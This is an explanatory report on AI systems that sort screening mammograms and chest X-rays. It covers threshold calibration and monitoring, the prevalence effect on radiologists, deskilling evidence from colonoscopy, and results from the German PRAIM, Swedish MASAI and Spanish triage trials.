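Developers handle some of this with rules about which images the AI may judge. Google's system rejects mammograms that show breast implants or have missing or extra views, and those cases would go to two human readers as usual. Such rules only cover problems that somebody foresaw. The Swiss software was licensed for all three makes of machine, and neither the screening programme nor its radiologists knew beforehand that the scores differed so much.

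### Can a hospital check its own filter?

The most useful precaution is probably to run the AI silently first, recording its decisions while radiologists read everything as usual. This is how the London researchers found their faulty threshold before it could affect anyone. It also shows which of the cancers radiologists found would have been missed by the filter.

But a silent trial has to be long to tell a good filter from a mediocre one. For *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran an AI alongside double reading in Birmingham for eight months, during which radiologists' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses. A filter that clears one cancer in 20 would clear about four of those 78 on average, but could easily clear two or seven by chance. That many cases would be enough only to expose a disastrous filter.

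Recalibrating the threshold on local data helps when the AI still ranks cases well. In Switzerland, setting a separate threshold for each machine reduced the share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7% and flagged two more of the cancers that radiologists had found. On the Philips machine, the AI still left eight of 33 such cancers unflagged. The researchers conclude that it may be better not to use the AI on some machines. As in the Danish simulation, they chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which makes the result look better than it should.

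The London team had to recalibrate before cancer outcomes were available, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. After recalibration, the AI met that target at one service (6.7% against the first reader's 4.7%) but not at the other (10% against 4.7%). Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, which makes gradual drift hard to spot. An AI can also have a normal recall rate while recalling the wrong women.

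Hospitals can monitor the scores without waiting for diagnoses. If a filter normally clears 60% of mammograms but suddenly clears 75% of those from one scanner, a few hundred examinations are enough to show that something has changed. Such an alarm would have picked out the Philips machine quickly. It can't show whether the change is harmful, but it gives the hospital a reason to pause the filter and investigate. Routine monitoring often falls short of this. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes it as largely manual and reactive. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), who monitor 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, found few published accounts of practical experience.

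A random audit addresses the missing outcomes more directly. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that ordinary quality checks compare radiologists' reports, so they can't be done when no radiologist writes one. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has cleared.

In breast screening, an audit would find few missed cancers. If a radiologist audits a tenth of the 6,000 cleared mammograms in the example, those 600 will contain 0.3 cancers on average. At 85% sensitivity, the radiologist would find about one cancer for every 40,000 women screened. The audit would be much better at detecting a breakdown. If the risk among cleared cases rose tenfold, to 1 in 200, the same 600 readings would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one cancer. A hospital could improve the odds by sampling more heavily near the cut-off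 and from new scanners. Audits should also work better for chest X-rays, where missed abnormalities are often more common.

The remaining option is to give every cleared case a second check. A second AI would be cheap, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each AI wrongly clears 5% of cancers, or three of the 60 in the example. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same cancer only about once in seven rounds of 10,000 women. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, both would miss an average of 1.6 cancers per round, so the second AI would catch only about half of the first one's misses.

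A human check costs more, and economic models differ on whether it is worth the money. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* compares having one radiologist read every mammogram with leaving those scored 0 to 7 to the AI alone. The second option saves about €21,000 in screening costs but loses 3.6 QALYs, so it saves less than €6,000 per QALY lost. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a British model, values a QALY at £20,000. By that standard, having a radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms is well worth the money.

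Yet in the British model, replacing both readers with AI saves £129 more per woman than replacing one, at a loss of only 0.0001 QALYs, or about £1.3 million saved for each QALY lost. The two models remove radiologists from different sets of cases and count different costs, so they aren't directly comparable. But the gap between their results is large enough to suggest that a hospital can't yet use published cost estimates to decide whether to pay someone to look at the cases its AI has cleared.

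## What changes for clinicians who see only the cases the AI passes on?

A radiologist who reads only the cases an AI passes on will probably find a larger share of the cancers than on an ordinary list and raise more false alarms per case. Part of this change is arithmetic and would happen even if the radiologist read every image exactly as before. The rest happens because people behave differently when what they are looking for becomes more common. The radiologist may also lose skills over the years, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

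### The same radiologists on a different pile

The example of 10,000 mammograms assumes that the radiologist finds 85% of cancers and clears 97% of healthy women, whichever cases the AI passes on. In practice, a radiologist's accuracy depends on which cases they read. The table uses an AI score of 0.20 to split the American mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues studied. The radiologists had read them all without AI, so the way they read doesn't differ between the columns.

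| | Cases the AI would clear | Cases it would pass on | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.26% | 2.2% | 0.76% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 63% | 90% | 83% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 93% | 88% | 92% |

Radiologists' sensitivity is higher on the cases the AI passes on because many of the cancers it would clear are also hard for people to see. Their specificity is lower because the AI removes many of the easiest healthy cases. A hospital that compared its figures before and after installing this filter would think its radiologists had become better at finding cancer and more likely to raise false alarms, even if they read scans the same way as before.

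The healthy cases that an AI passes on can look quite suspicious. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 240 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had both scored in their top 5% for cancer risk, half from women with cancer and half from women without it. The AI had marked calcifications (small calcium deposits) with no other abnormality in about 70% of the healthy cases, compared with 25% of the cancers. Very dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour or imitate one, was also more common among the healthy women (11% against 3%). In practice, the cases passed on would include harder healthy ones than these, because the researchers chose only healthy cases that both original radiologists had called normal.

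### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a laboratory experiment in which viewers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a target, and the viewer reports one if the evidence passes a personal threshold. If H is the share of targets reported and F is the share of target-free images wrongly reported, then

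ability to tell targets apart: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A viewer who only raises the threshold misses more targets and gives fewer false alarms, while d′ stays the same.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between rare and common targets. When targets were rare, people used a much higher threshold for reporting one (an effect size of 1.80, interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no clear change (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported the largest effects.

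Cancer is more common among the cases an AI filter passes on, so these results predict that clinicians will lower their threshold for reporting it, missing fewer cancers but raising more false alarms. However, the effect of prevalence was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and in some recent experiments it disappeared without that feedback. Radiologists seldom find out quickly about the cancers they miss, so laboratory studies may overstate how much their threshold would change.

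### Do radiologists respond the same way?

Two studies of mammography found that radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancer is common. The results for false alarms are harder to interpret.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an American hospital over nine months, slowly enough to keep prevalence at about 1%. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

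In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand gave three Swedish radiologists 758 old screening mammograms without telling them that half came from women with cancer. Both the original screening and the experiment used two readers and a consensus discussion. The table includes d′ and c, calculated from the published rates.

| Setting | Cancers found | False alarms | d′ | c |
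|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans, in the clinic | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | +0.16 |
| Evans, half with cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |
| Al-Bazzaz, original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | +0.93 |
| Al-Bazzaz, half with cancer | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.21 |

The threshold fell in both studies, as the laboratory work predicts. But d′ also changed, and in opposite directions, so prevalence wasn't the only cause. In the Swedish study, false alarms rose from 2% to 33%, whereas a lower threshold alone would have raised them to only about 6%. The most likely explanation is that the experiment withheld each woman's earlier mammograms and medical history, which the original radiologists could consult. The experiment also used different readers, and none of them had to tell a healthy woman that she needed more tests. The Swedish result is therefore not a reliable forecast of how many false alarms a filter would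 cause.

A filter also changes prevalence far less than these experiments did. In the worked example, prevalence rises from 0.6% to 1.4%. That is about 2% of the distance from 1% to 50% in percentage points, but about a fifth in log-odds. We don't know which scale better describes how radiologists respond. If their threshold moved a fifth as much as in the American study, the radiologist in the example would find about one more cancer. Matching the number found without a filter would take two or three more. A larger shift could achieve that, but with about 190 false alarms instead of 118, which is still well below the 298 without a filter.

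A Spanish-led trial suggests that radiologists recall women more readily when they see only the cases an AI passes on. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied 31,301 women, comparing ordinary double reading with a system in which AI cleared the low-risk cases and radiologists read the rest. With the AI filter, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which means about six more false alarms per 1,000 women. If radiologists had read the remaining cases as before, false alarms should have fallen. But they also had AI support while reading, so the higher prevalence of cancer in those cases may not be why they recalled more women.

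The effect should reverse for radiologists who read cases labelled low risk, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues point out. Some programmes keep one human reader for these cases as a safeguard. That reader will expect to find nothing and may miss more of the few cancers among them.

### A shorter list may be a more tiring one

Removing easy cases cuts reading time by less than it cuts the number of cases. Suppose a radiologist spends 20 seconds on each mammogram the AI would clear and 60 seconds on each one it would pass on. In the example of 10,000 women, the filter removes 60% of the cases but only a third of the reading time. The saving shrinks further if radiologists slow down when they expect more disease. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues report in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found this slowdown.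 The extra scrutiny did not make those readers more accurate.

The effect on radiologists also depends on how the hospital uses the saved time. If they go home earlier or take longer breaks, a filter should make their day easier. If the hospital fills the time with more of the cases the AI passes on, radiologists lose the quick normal images that used to come between the difficult ones. Those images may have given them a rest, or may have been monotonous enough to let their attention drift.

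Researchers often assume that clinicians will benefit overall from the lighter workload. Vasilev and colleagues found that AI could clear between 15% and 99.8% of chest X-rays, depending on the study, and they argue that this would free radiologists to concentrate on complex cases. In AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*, researchers expect less fatigue among mammogram readers. Both expectations are reasonable, but they rest on counts of cleared images rather than measurements of readers' fatigue.

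### What should the AI pass on with a case?

When a case appears on the list, the radiologist can infer that cancer is more likely than usual, even if the hospital provides no other information. Telling radiologists the risk (about 1 in 70 in the worked example) would be better than leaving them to guess it.

Showing the AI's score and marks has mixed effects. Six weeks after their first session, the radiologists in the Swedish experiment read the same mammograms again with the score and marks shown. False alarms fell from 33% to 14%, but cancers found also fell, from 81% to 75%. They found 16 cancers they had missed before and missed 39 they had found. Their d′ rose from 1.3 to about 1.8, so the AI helped them tell cancer from healthy tissue, but it also made them less willing to call anything suspicious. They changed 168 individual readings from suspicious to normal, 57 of them wrongly,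 and only six the other way. Some of these changes might have happened on any second reading.

The AI's settings probably determined the direction of the change. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and the experiment treated anything below 40 as negative, to match radiologists in ordinary screening. That threshold could cause problems when the AI is used as a filter, because it has to pass on many cases with fairly low scores. A radiologist may find a score of 12 reassuring, even though it may be too high for the AI to clear the case safely.

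A marked region gives the radiologist something specific to check. Both models marked the right place in at least one view for 119 of the 120 high-scoring cancers that Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed. Marks on healthy women's mammograms are the problem, though earlier mammograms seem to help radiologists judge them. The reviewing radiologists rated 93% of the healthy cases as normal when they had earlier images to compare, and 58% of a similar group when they did not. They knew that none of these women had cancer, so the percentages themselves mean little, but that knowledge can't explain the difference between the groups.

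The dermatology experiments described earlier tested explanations, but not on cases already filtered by an AI, and the handover experiments had conflicting results on whether advice helps with the passed cases. For now, the safest choice is probably to supply the patient's earlier images with every case and to let the radiologist record a first opinion before seeing the AI's mark or score.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

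The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients'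 age and sex made little difference.

Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes over the same period could have affected the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance if their initial rates were unusually high.

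The results from days when the AI was on fit both explanations. Detection on those days was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Pooled trials suggest that AI raises detection by about eight points, so the rate should have been well above 28.4% if nothing else had changed. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered detection on all days, whether the AI was on or off. Or the doctors could have become less careful, with the AI making up for about half of the loss.

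If the second explanation is right, it affects how we judge human-AI teams. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomized trials compare assisted doctors with doctors who also use the AI on other days. If regular use makes those doctors worse without it, the AI will appear to help more than it does. At the Polish centres, the assisted teams did better than the unassisted doctors of the same months but not the unassisted doctors of the months before. A team can therefore meet the definition of augmentation because doctors have become worse at working without the AI.

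A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
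|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of that gain remained once the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

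Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. That sounds more like a lapse in vigilance than a loss of skill, but it would still matter in a hospital that keeps its AI and sometimes has to work without it.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline. But a comment on it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The commentators suspect that the AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was observational, so the patients in the two groups may have differed.

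*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. In a letter with the same title as that study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply be moving their effort to other parts of the job, which they see as harmful only if hospitals let the skills needed without AI disappear. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating", which seems the right weight to give it.

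### Bainbridge's argument, and doctors in training

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this worry about industrial plants and similar systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. The operator then has to handle the hardest situations, often at short notice, with less practice at the ordinary work that used to build the necessary skill. She concluded that automation can make a skilled operator more important.

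This argument applies only partly to an AI filter. In colonoscopy the doctor still examines every patient, but a radiologist who works with a filter never sees the cases it clears. In the worked example, the radiologist reads only 4,000 of the 10,000 mammograms but still sees 57 of the 60 cancers. The radiologist therefore gets almost as much practice at recognizing cancer, though much less with ordinary healthy breasts. If the AI fails, the department suddenly has two and a half times as many cases to read.

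Filtered mammograms could be better than unfiltered ones for teaching trainees what cancer looks like, because 4,000 of them would include 57 cancers rather than about 24. But trainees who read only filtered cases would see few plainly normal images, so they might not learn how much healthy breasts vary. They would also never see the cancers that the AI clears, and as radiologists they might be weakest at finding those.

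It is unclear whether trainees lose out in practice. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors and the AI did not remove any cases. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls similar fears that doctors trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says surgeons now rarely need to, because the newer methods can handle many of the complications. AI could also make some older skills less necessary, but a surgeon usually notices a complication, while a radiologist may never hear about a cancer in a case the AI cleared.

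The obvious remedy is regular work without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled sessions with it switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. When the AI filters cases, this means giving radiologists some unfiltered lists. The random audit of cleared cases described earlier would provide some of this practice, but it would include so few cancers that trainees would learn mostly about healthy breasts. To teach trainees what the AI misses, a hospital would have to collect the cancers its AI had cleared and mix them into training lists. Evans and colleagues showed that staff can slip known cases into everyday work without radiologists noticing. Whether this improves detection is less clear, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having a second person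 read every image.

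## What has happened in screening programmes where AI sorts the cases?

Breast screening programmes that use AI to sort mammograms have generally found more cancers than two radiologists working without it, often with far fewer human readings. In most of them, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. There is much less evidence about letting an AI clear mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

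Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check, had already spread through American clinics when large studies led by Joshua Fenton (2007) and Constance Lehman (2015) found no gain in accuracy. Those findings are a reason for caution about newer AI systems, although the older software only helped radiologists read each case. The newer systems also influence which cases get the most human attention, and researchers have tested them on hundreds of thousands of women.

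### Germany: radiologists who could choose

The largest study is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, known as PRAIM. It covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. An AI from the company Vara analysed every examination, but radiologists could use its results only in Vara's viewer. Two of the 119 radiologists read each examination, and each chose independently whether to use that viewer or their usual software. The examination counted towards the AI group (260,739 women) if at least one of them used Vara's viewer, and towards the control group (201,079 women) if neither did.

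The viewer tagged the least suspicious 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a safety net like the one in the German simulation described earlier, except that the radiologist made the final decision. If the radiologist read the case and found nothing, the viewer then showed an alert and marked a region, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

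| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The main result, after adjustment, is a 17.6% rise in detection (interval 5.7% to 30.8%) with no clear change in recalls. The adjustment was necessary because of what the researchers call reading behaviour bias. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer for the cases tagged normal, which it listed together for quick reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. This gave the AI group more than its share of easy healthy cases. The radiologists switched because Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images at once, and because consensus conferences run more smoothly when everyone has marked the images in the same software.

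The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan. They weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched on which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal. This increased the difference in detection. It also turned a 16% excess of recalls in the AI group into a slight deficit, presumably because the radiologists who used the AI most also recalled the most women.

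The gain in detection is probably real, since the unadjusted figures were better in the AI group even though its cases were easier. However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the adjustment. A placebo analysis found no sign of remaining bias, though its interval ran from −10% to +12%. Among cases not tagged normal, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. If the weighting did not remove that difference, the results would slightly overstate the AI's benefit. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

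The safety net shows more directly what the AI contributed. It issued alerts in 2,233 cases that a radiologist had read as unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of those recalls found cancer, compared with about one in seven recalls in the AI group as a whole. The researchers say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the cases with rejected alerts were also cancers.

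In the AI group, radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged normal, or about 1 in 7,700. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 1 in 4,300. They recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women in the AI group than in the control group (1.2% against 1.1%), so the lower detection rate may not mean that the tag made them careless. It could equally come from chance or from which cases they chose to open in which viewer.

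More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Some of these growths would never have become dangerous, and finding them (overdiagnosis) leads to unnecessary treatment. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

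### Sweden: a randomized trial

In the MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned each mammogram to AI-supported or standard reading, so radiologists could not choose their cases. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,915 women at four sites.

An AI called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. Those scoring 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. Transpara's maker had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists turned on these marks after first looking at the images themselves.

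Hernström and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the AI's score from the start, hoping that the prevalence effect described in the last section would reduce false alarms in low-scoring cases and missed cancers in high-scoring ones. They also told the radiologists to recall every woman with a score in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was obviously false. The radiologists recalled only 39% of these women, so they were not just following the AI.

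*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports two years of follow-up on the same women. The table combines both reports, with the number of interval cancers calculated from the published rates.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
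| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers found within the period | 420 | 355 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, the programme found 29% more cancers and needed 44% fewer readings, but had seven more false alarms. This is the best evidence so far that a human-AI team can do better than humans alone in routine screening.

The follow-up results are reassuring but less dramatic. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The estimate was 12% fewer, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI therefore stayed within the limit, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers. An expert panel also calls the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

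Sensitivity rose more clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. In this trial,

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

and this measure needs some care. The two groups were of almost equal size and should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more in total. Some of those would presumably have turned up at the next screening, so the AI helped to find them earlier. Some might never have caused harm, and chance may account for others. All of them raise measured sensitivity, but only earlier detection of a dangerous cancer helps the patient.

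The types of cancer found give some reason for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small. There was no increase in low-grade DCIS. If the AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the next screening round should find fewer of them, and fewer large ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the three MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

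ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) puts a stronger claim in its headline. The AI group did have fewer interval cancers above 2 centimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 against 59). But Gommers and colleagues offered these counts only as description, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

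### Giving the AI one reader's place

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI all read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. If any of the three flagged a case, radiologists discussed it at a consensus meeting, where they could see the AI's findings, and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

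*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* (Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues, 2025) reports that two radiologists found 250 cancers, while one radiologist and the AI found 261. The AI alone found about 245, or 98% as many as the two radiologists. The two radiologists and the AI together found about 8% more than the two radiologists alone.

This is one of the few studies on current patients with a score for the AI alone, so it provides some evidence about synergy. The pair found about 16 more cancers than the AI alone, but with more recalls. The design almost guaranteed this. Either reader's flag was enough to send a case to the meeting, so adding a radiologist could only increase the number of cancers found and the number of false alarms. Compared with double reading, the pair found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls.

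Even the AI "alone" relied on radiologists, who dismissed many of its flags at the meeting. A programme that recalled every woman the AI flagged would have had more false alarms.

In the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues, the AI acted as an extra reader and flagged 1,345 women whom routine double reading had not recalled. Radiologists looked again, usually for less than 30 seconds, and recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. In four of those 11 cases, radiologists had already discussed the images and decided not to recall the woman. Radiologists most often dismissed a flag because earlier mammograms showed the same thing, and the AI had not taken those mammograms into account well enough for the flag to be useful.

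### Clearing mammograms that nobody reads

The Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, which found more cancers but recalled more women, comes closest to a live test of an AI filter in breast screening. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the filter reduced radiologists' readings by 63.6%, but that recalls rose by more than the researchers had agreed to accept.

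The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. The AI cleared mammograms scoring 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every mammogram also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could see what would have been missed if the cleared mammograms had gone without a human reader.

According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI method and standard reading together found 252 cancers. The AI method found 54 that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI method missed. Of those 24, the AI had cleared 11, and radiologists using the AI had read the other 13 without recalling the women. The gains in detection came from the cases that radiologists read with AI support, because clearing the other cases saved work but could not find any cancers.

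The AI cleared 19,917 examinations, so the 11 cancers mean a risk of about 1 in 1,800. That is close to the break-even point of 1 in 2,100 in the example of 10,000 mammograms, and it excludes any cancers that radiologists also missed. Nine of the 11 were in women examined by tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin image slices. The published shares imply a risk in cleared cases of about 1 in 1,000 for tomosynthesis and 1 in 5,400 for ordinary mammography, though the exact ratio is unreliable with so few cancers. The AI may be worse at reading tomosynthesis, or radiologists may see cancers there that nobody could see on an ordinary mammogram.

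The PRAIM researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The safety net would have more than made up for the 20 cancers missed among the examinations tagged normal. But the calculation was retrospective and covers only cancers found at screening.

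Older simulations can overestimate how many cancers would be found. Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, applied an AI to mammograms from a Turkish programme. The examinations with the lowest scores included 39% of the healthy ones and five of the 105 cancers, only one of which radiologists had originally found. That is a promising result for a filter. The researchers also estimated that a single radiologist reading the remaining cases would find 100 cancers, compared with the 68 the programme had found. But this estimate assumes that the radiologist would catch every cancer the AI passed on, including those that two radiologists had missed.

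### Normal chest X-rays

AI filters have gone further in chest radiography, where many X-rays are of healthy people who need a check for a job or a visa. The review by Vasilev and colleagues includes a Russian study of 575,549 preventive X-rays, taken from a continuous flow of new images, and a study of 1.3 million X-rays from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates that were already using the software. The table gives results for five of the review's 11 studies, calculated from its counts.

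| Setting | X-rays cleared | Abnormal among cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive checks, Russia | 55% | 1 in 1,100 | 0.1% |
| Visa centres, Emirates | 71% | 1 in 1,250 | 3.8% |
| Health checks, South Korea | 43% | 1 in 140 | 2.8% |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 53% | 1 in 49 | 8.0% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 9% | 1 in 13 | 0.9% |

The Danish AI missed a smaller share of abnormal X-rays than the Emirati one, but the X-rays it cleared were about a hundred times as likely to be abnormal, because most of the Danish X-rays were abnormal and nearly all of the Emirati ones were normal. An AI that is safe for screening visa applicants may therefore be unsafe in a hospital, even if it works just as well there. The studies also defined "abnormal" differently, and their counts don't separate trivial findings from tumours.

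The Russian figures look too good. In the review's reconstruction, all 260,058 X-rays that the AI passed on were abnormal, so it raised no false alarms. This would mean that 45% of people at a preventive check had an abnormal chest X-ray, although the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. The reconstruction probably counts every X-ray the AI did not clear as truly abnormal. Vasilev led both the study and the review, which rates the study's risk of bias as low.

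Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice. That seems premature for hospitals, since only two of the 11 studies they reviewed followed new patients as they arrived. The case for using them is stronger in large groups of mostly healthy people. The reviewers blame legal barriers for the shortage of trials in real conditions.

### How much work does sorting save?

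A 44% cut in readings would reduce a breast clinic's need for radiologists by much less than 44%, because they spend most of their time on other work, such as examining women with symptoms. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce that to 4.5% and save about 3.3 full-time positions nationwide.

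Extra recalls can also easily cancel the time saved on reading. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and an hour for assessing a woman who has been recalled, so one extra recall takes as much time as 60 readings. If the recall rate in Norway rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI had saved.

By the same estimates, the AI in MASAI saved about 800 hours of reading and added about 80 hours of assessments. In the Spanish trial, the filter saved about 660 hours of reading but added about 220 hours of assessments, which cancelled a third of the saving. Both programmes still saved time overall, though these figures leave out the time needed to install, test and monitor the software.

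In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Leaving the examinations tagged normal unread would have removed 59% of examinations in the AI group but only about 46% of the reading time.

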